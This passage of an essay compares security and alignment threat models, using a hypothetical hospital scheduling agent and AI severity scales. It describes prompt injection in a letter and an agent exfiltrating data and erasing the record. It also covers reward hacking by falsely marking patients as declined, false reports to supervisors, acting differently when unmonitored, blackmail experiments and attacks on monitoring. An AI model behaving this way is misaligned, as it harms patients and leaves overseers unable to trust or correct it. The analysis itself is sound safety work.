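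CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps coordinate the repair of software flaws, is drafting a version with decision tables in place of arithmetic. In CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, the urgency of a repair depends on the agent's autonomy, the damage a compromise could do, and whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. Suppose the hospital's agent has significant autonomy within its job, and a compromise would disrupt a major part of the hospital's work. The recommendation is to respond immediately if criminals are exploiting the flaw, but to wait for the next scheduled repair if the agent does the same damage by itself, because there are no attackers.

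CERT/CC's draft *AIVSS Predictability and Influence* has a category called "deceptiveness potential", which it rates by how human the output seems, from plain structured text to impersonation and deepfakes. A false entry in a booking log would therefore get the lowest rating, while an honest voice assistant that imitated a human receptionist could get the highest. The definition refers to AI-written vulnerability reports, so CERT/CC may have had a narrower problem in mind. The draft is also visibly unfinished.

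Anthropic proposed a different scale in July 2026, for jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. It combines how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The score depends on what technology is already available. In the company's example, a jailbroken model that discovered Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have scored highly in December 2021, when the flaw was new. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is sensible for misuse, but it cannot rate a model that misbehaves when no attacker is involved, because it measures what an attacker gains.

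Grading an agent's actions does not require identifying an attacker. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) ranks an agent's worst action on a scale from L0 to L6. An action the agent cannot undo, such as permanently deleting a file, is L3, and sending data to an outside address is L4. Sending out data and then deleting the record of the transfer is L6. No successful attacks had been reported against one defence, but the scale showed that the agent still took an action outside its permitted scope. The researchers designed the scale for prompt injection, but most of the levels would also apply to an agent that nobody had hijacked. It would still miss the hospital agent's lie, which involves no forbidden use of a tool.

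Others have rated apparent deception directly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that discussed behaving differently when unmonitored, in response to prompts about privacy and reduced oversight. The researchers did not infer a hidden intention from this, but they rated it as highly severe, partly because it recurred across similar prompts. Recurrence is good evidence that a result is real, but a poor measure of danger. If a model deceived its operators once in 10,000 tasks, and only when the stakes were high, the deception would be hard to reproduce and could do far more harm.

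### What employers pay security staff to prevent

If patient records leak, a regulator may fine the hospital, newspapers will report the leak, and the head of security may lose their job. If the agent double-books people who speak little English, the security team is unlikely to face any of these consequences. Employers also set the team's targets and training budget. A team member who wanted to spend a month studying how the agent treats patients would need approval from a manager, who could reasonably say it was another department's job.

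Career paths also tend to keep security practitioners away from the problems that worry alignment researchers. Many practitioners first deal with AI because their employer adds it to their duties, or because they want a promotion. The jobs they find are mostly in protecting companies' AI systems or in compliance. Jobs on alignment problems are harder to find and often require a research background. So a practitioner who becomes convinced that a model might deceive its operators may have no obvious way to start working on that problem.

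Regulation could change what employers pay for. A hospital is unlikely to spend money because of an argument about catastrophic risk, but it will spend it to meet a legal requirement. If the law required hospitals to assess how an agent might harm patients, they would have to budget for the work and train some of their staff to do it. But people who are rewarded for passing an audit learn what the auditor checks, so a rule that covers only data protection will produce experts in data protection.

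The repairs a security team is used to making may also narrow its view. Engineers can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. Fixing a learned habit such as double-booking may require new training data or another round of training, and the hospital cannot retrain a model it rents. It can only change the agent's instructions, restrict what the agent may do, or accept the risk.

### Does alignment research neglect present systems?

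Alignment researchers mostly study models far more capable than a scheduling agent needs to be. The hospital's agent may run on a cheap model several versions old, which a contractor connected to the calendar. Research into whether a leading model would sabotage its developer does little to protect the hospital if anyone can cancel a clinic with a cleverly worded text message. Security practitioners who work on such systems have sometimes found that people in AI safety consider the work too short-term to count as safety work.

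The usual reply is that it made sense for a small field to work on what others ignored, since millions of security staff already protect ordinary organisations and very few people were preparing for AI systems that could cause a global catastrophe. This is a good answer about stolen passwords and ransomware but a poor one about double-booking, which security staff aren't preparing for either.

Alignment researchers can also point out that their work reaches deployed systems. The hospital's agent, too, was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues credit such training with reducing accidental harm. They add that researchers concerned with existential risks increasingly consider adversaries. The distinction between future and present models has also blurred since the summer of 2026, when agents under test attacked real companies.

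Khlaaf's more basic objection is that AI developers have confused a safe system with one that does what its makers intend. In safety engineering, those are separate requirements. A self-driving car's makers intend it to move into the correct lane before a turn. To be safe, it must also not cross a lane boundary if another road user would then have to brake, speed up or swerve by more than two metres per second squared. The hospital's agent fills empty slots, as its makers intend, but does harm in the process.

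Many alignment researchers would answer that they want models to respect human values, not only the wishes of whoever pays for them. Khlaaf responds that even a well-intended specification leads to harms nobody foresaw, so somebody still has to look for them. She is right, but her method also needs alignment research. Suppose the hospital adds the rule against double-booking any language group more than others. An agent that has learned to game its targets could satisfy the rule by recording patients' languages incorrectly. A safety requirement helps only if the agent meets it as intended or someone can detect that it has not.

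### Constructed scenarios and late testing

Critics also complain that alignment researchers rely on invented situations, such as the fictional company in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The researchers can reply that they have to provoke rare and serious failures to study them in time, just as car makers crash cars on purpose instead of waiting for customers to have accidents.

Engineers choose the speed and angle of a crash test using records of many real collisions, but alignment researchers have few records of real misbehaviour to guide their tests, though the incidents of 2026 have begun to provide some.

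Hazard analysis is a partial remedy. Khlaaf's template has columns for the setting, the people involved and the event that triggers the harm. For the blackmail experiment, it would describe an agent that reads private email, can send messages without approval, and learns that it will be replaced. The hospital could then check whether its own agent meets those conditions, even though nobody knows how likely the blackmail is. Most scheduling agents would not need access to executives' email, so the hospital could remove that condition.

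Critics have also said that alignment researchers were late to test defences against attackers who adapt. The researchers can reply that Paul Christiano proposed repeated red teaming in 2016, and that adaptive attackers also broke filters from AI security companies.

The practice has improved, as METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring shows. But alignment researchers have a difficulty that security practitioners do not. The opponent that worries them most is a future model, which may be more capable than the people or present-day models that stand in for it in tests. A defence that survives those tests could still fail against the future model.

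### When the person giving the orders has permission

Now suppose a manager at the hospital is under pressure to shorten the average wait. The manager tells the agent to offer patients over 80 only early morning appointments at a distant clinic. Many of them decline and drop off the waiting list, and the average wait falls.

The manager has a valid password and the authority to set booking rules. Insider-threat programmes look for staff who harm their employer, but on paper the hospital benefits. If alignment means doing what developers and users intend, an agent that obeys the manager is aligned.

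AI developers' rules also rely on authorisation. Anthropic classes some hacking tasks as useful to both attackers and defenders, and says the legitimate cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". This distinction works for a security test because the owner of a computer can consent to someone breaking into it. But the manager's authority does not include the patients' consent, and access controls cannot provide it.

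Developers can partly defend against this by training a model to refuse instructions that discriminate against old people. But the agent would have to recognise the instruction as discriminatory, and a manager can present it as a trial of morning clinics. A developer whose model overrules hospital managers is also making a decision that regulators or courts might be better placed to make.

### The people in the logs

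Both communities want good records of what agents do. In OWASP's rubric, an agent gets the lowest score for opacity if people can trace everything it does. A hospital whose agent texts with patients could therefore lower the agent's opacity score by storing every message from patients and every correction a receptionist makes. CVSS counts it as damage if outsiders read those messages, but not if the hospital or the agent's supplier does.

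The people in these records may have good reasons to object. A patient who mentions an abortion or a court date to explain a missed appointment is writing to a booking service, and may not expect an engineer to read the message. A receptionist who often overrides the agent may be protecting patients from its mistakes, but the overrides can look like poor performance in a log.

OWASP warns that traceability and privacy may come into "direct conflict" when agents use techniques that keep data hidden during processing, and that this will need new forms of governance. The conflict already exists in ordinary logs. Khlaaf at least raises the issue in her method, which lists the people whose data a system uses, and she mentions their lack of consent. But being listed in an assessor's table does not give a patient the right to see the record, correct it or refuse.

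### AI as a national security asset

Some security practitioners who are sceptical of AI catastrophe worry instead that surveillance could help a totalitarian government entrench itself. Such fears are one reason critics object to treating AI as a national security asset. Security work on an AI system is meant to protect the people who depend on it, but these critics argue that a national security policy puts first the handful of companies that build the most capable models and the country's lead over its rivals.

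Under the pressure for secrecy and speed that these critics fear, governments may demand access to models, require companies to monitor users, restrict open models or limit who can buy computing power. Each measure may be justified on its own, but together they could make the leading laboratories more attractive targets for spies and for anyone who wants to control the technology.

Export controls restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until about the start of July 2026. Anthropic then made Fable 5 available again to all users worldwide. According to Quartz (2026), the company concluded that the industry had no consistent way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and began work on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also promised selected government partners more early access to future models.

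A foreign hospital whose scheduling agent ran on a restricted model could have lost access to the model without any attack or misbehaviour. A good security team might have planned for the loss of a supplier, since availability is one of its goals, but it would probably have imagined a bankruptcy or a broken data centre rather than a restriction. The severity scale measures how much a jailbreak helps attackers, so it may help a government decide when a restriction is justified, but it does not account for the harm a restriction does to users.

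Governments have serious answers to these criticisms. A model that can find flaws in hospital software endangers hospitals everywhere, and a temporary restriction may give defenders time to make repairs. National security can also be a reason for disclosure. Anthropic quotes the American government's position that disclosing a newly discovered software flaw is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". The criticisms are therefore a weak argument against every restriction. They better support considering the harm restrictions do to people outside the laboratories, which neither community's threat models usually include.

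### The hospital under both threat models

In the table below, "yes" means that someone using the threat model would have a reason to look for the problem, not that they would prevent it.

| What goes wrong | Security threat model | Alignment threat model |
|---|---|---|
| A letter contains a hidden instruction to send out patient records | Yes | Only in part, since the agent may be trying to serve the hospital |
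| A thief logs in with a receptionist's password | Yes | No |
| The agent marks patients as having declined although it never contacted them, which shortens the average wait | No, because it may edit those entries | Yes, as reward hacking |
| The agent gives its supervisor false reports | Only if it tampers with protected logs | Yes |
| The agent double-books patients who speak little English | No | No, if the managers wanted only fuller clinics |
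| A manager uses the agent to push old people off the list | No, because the manager has permission | No, if the agent does as it is told |
| The supplier's staff read patients' messages to check on the agent | No, because the hospital has allowed it | No, because this is part of monitoring |
| A government restricts the model and bookings stop | Only as the loss of a supplier | No |

A hospital with staff from both communities would have reason to look for the first four problems. It might still overlook the other four, because in those cases nobody has broken in and the agent has not disobeyed anyone.

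A hazard analysis could include all eight if the assessors thought of them. Khlaaf recommends that assessors come from policy, safety, security, engineering and law. The hospital would benefit from adding a patient and a receptionist, because they may be the first to notice that the same families are always left waiting.
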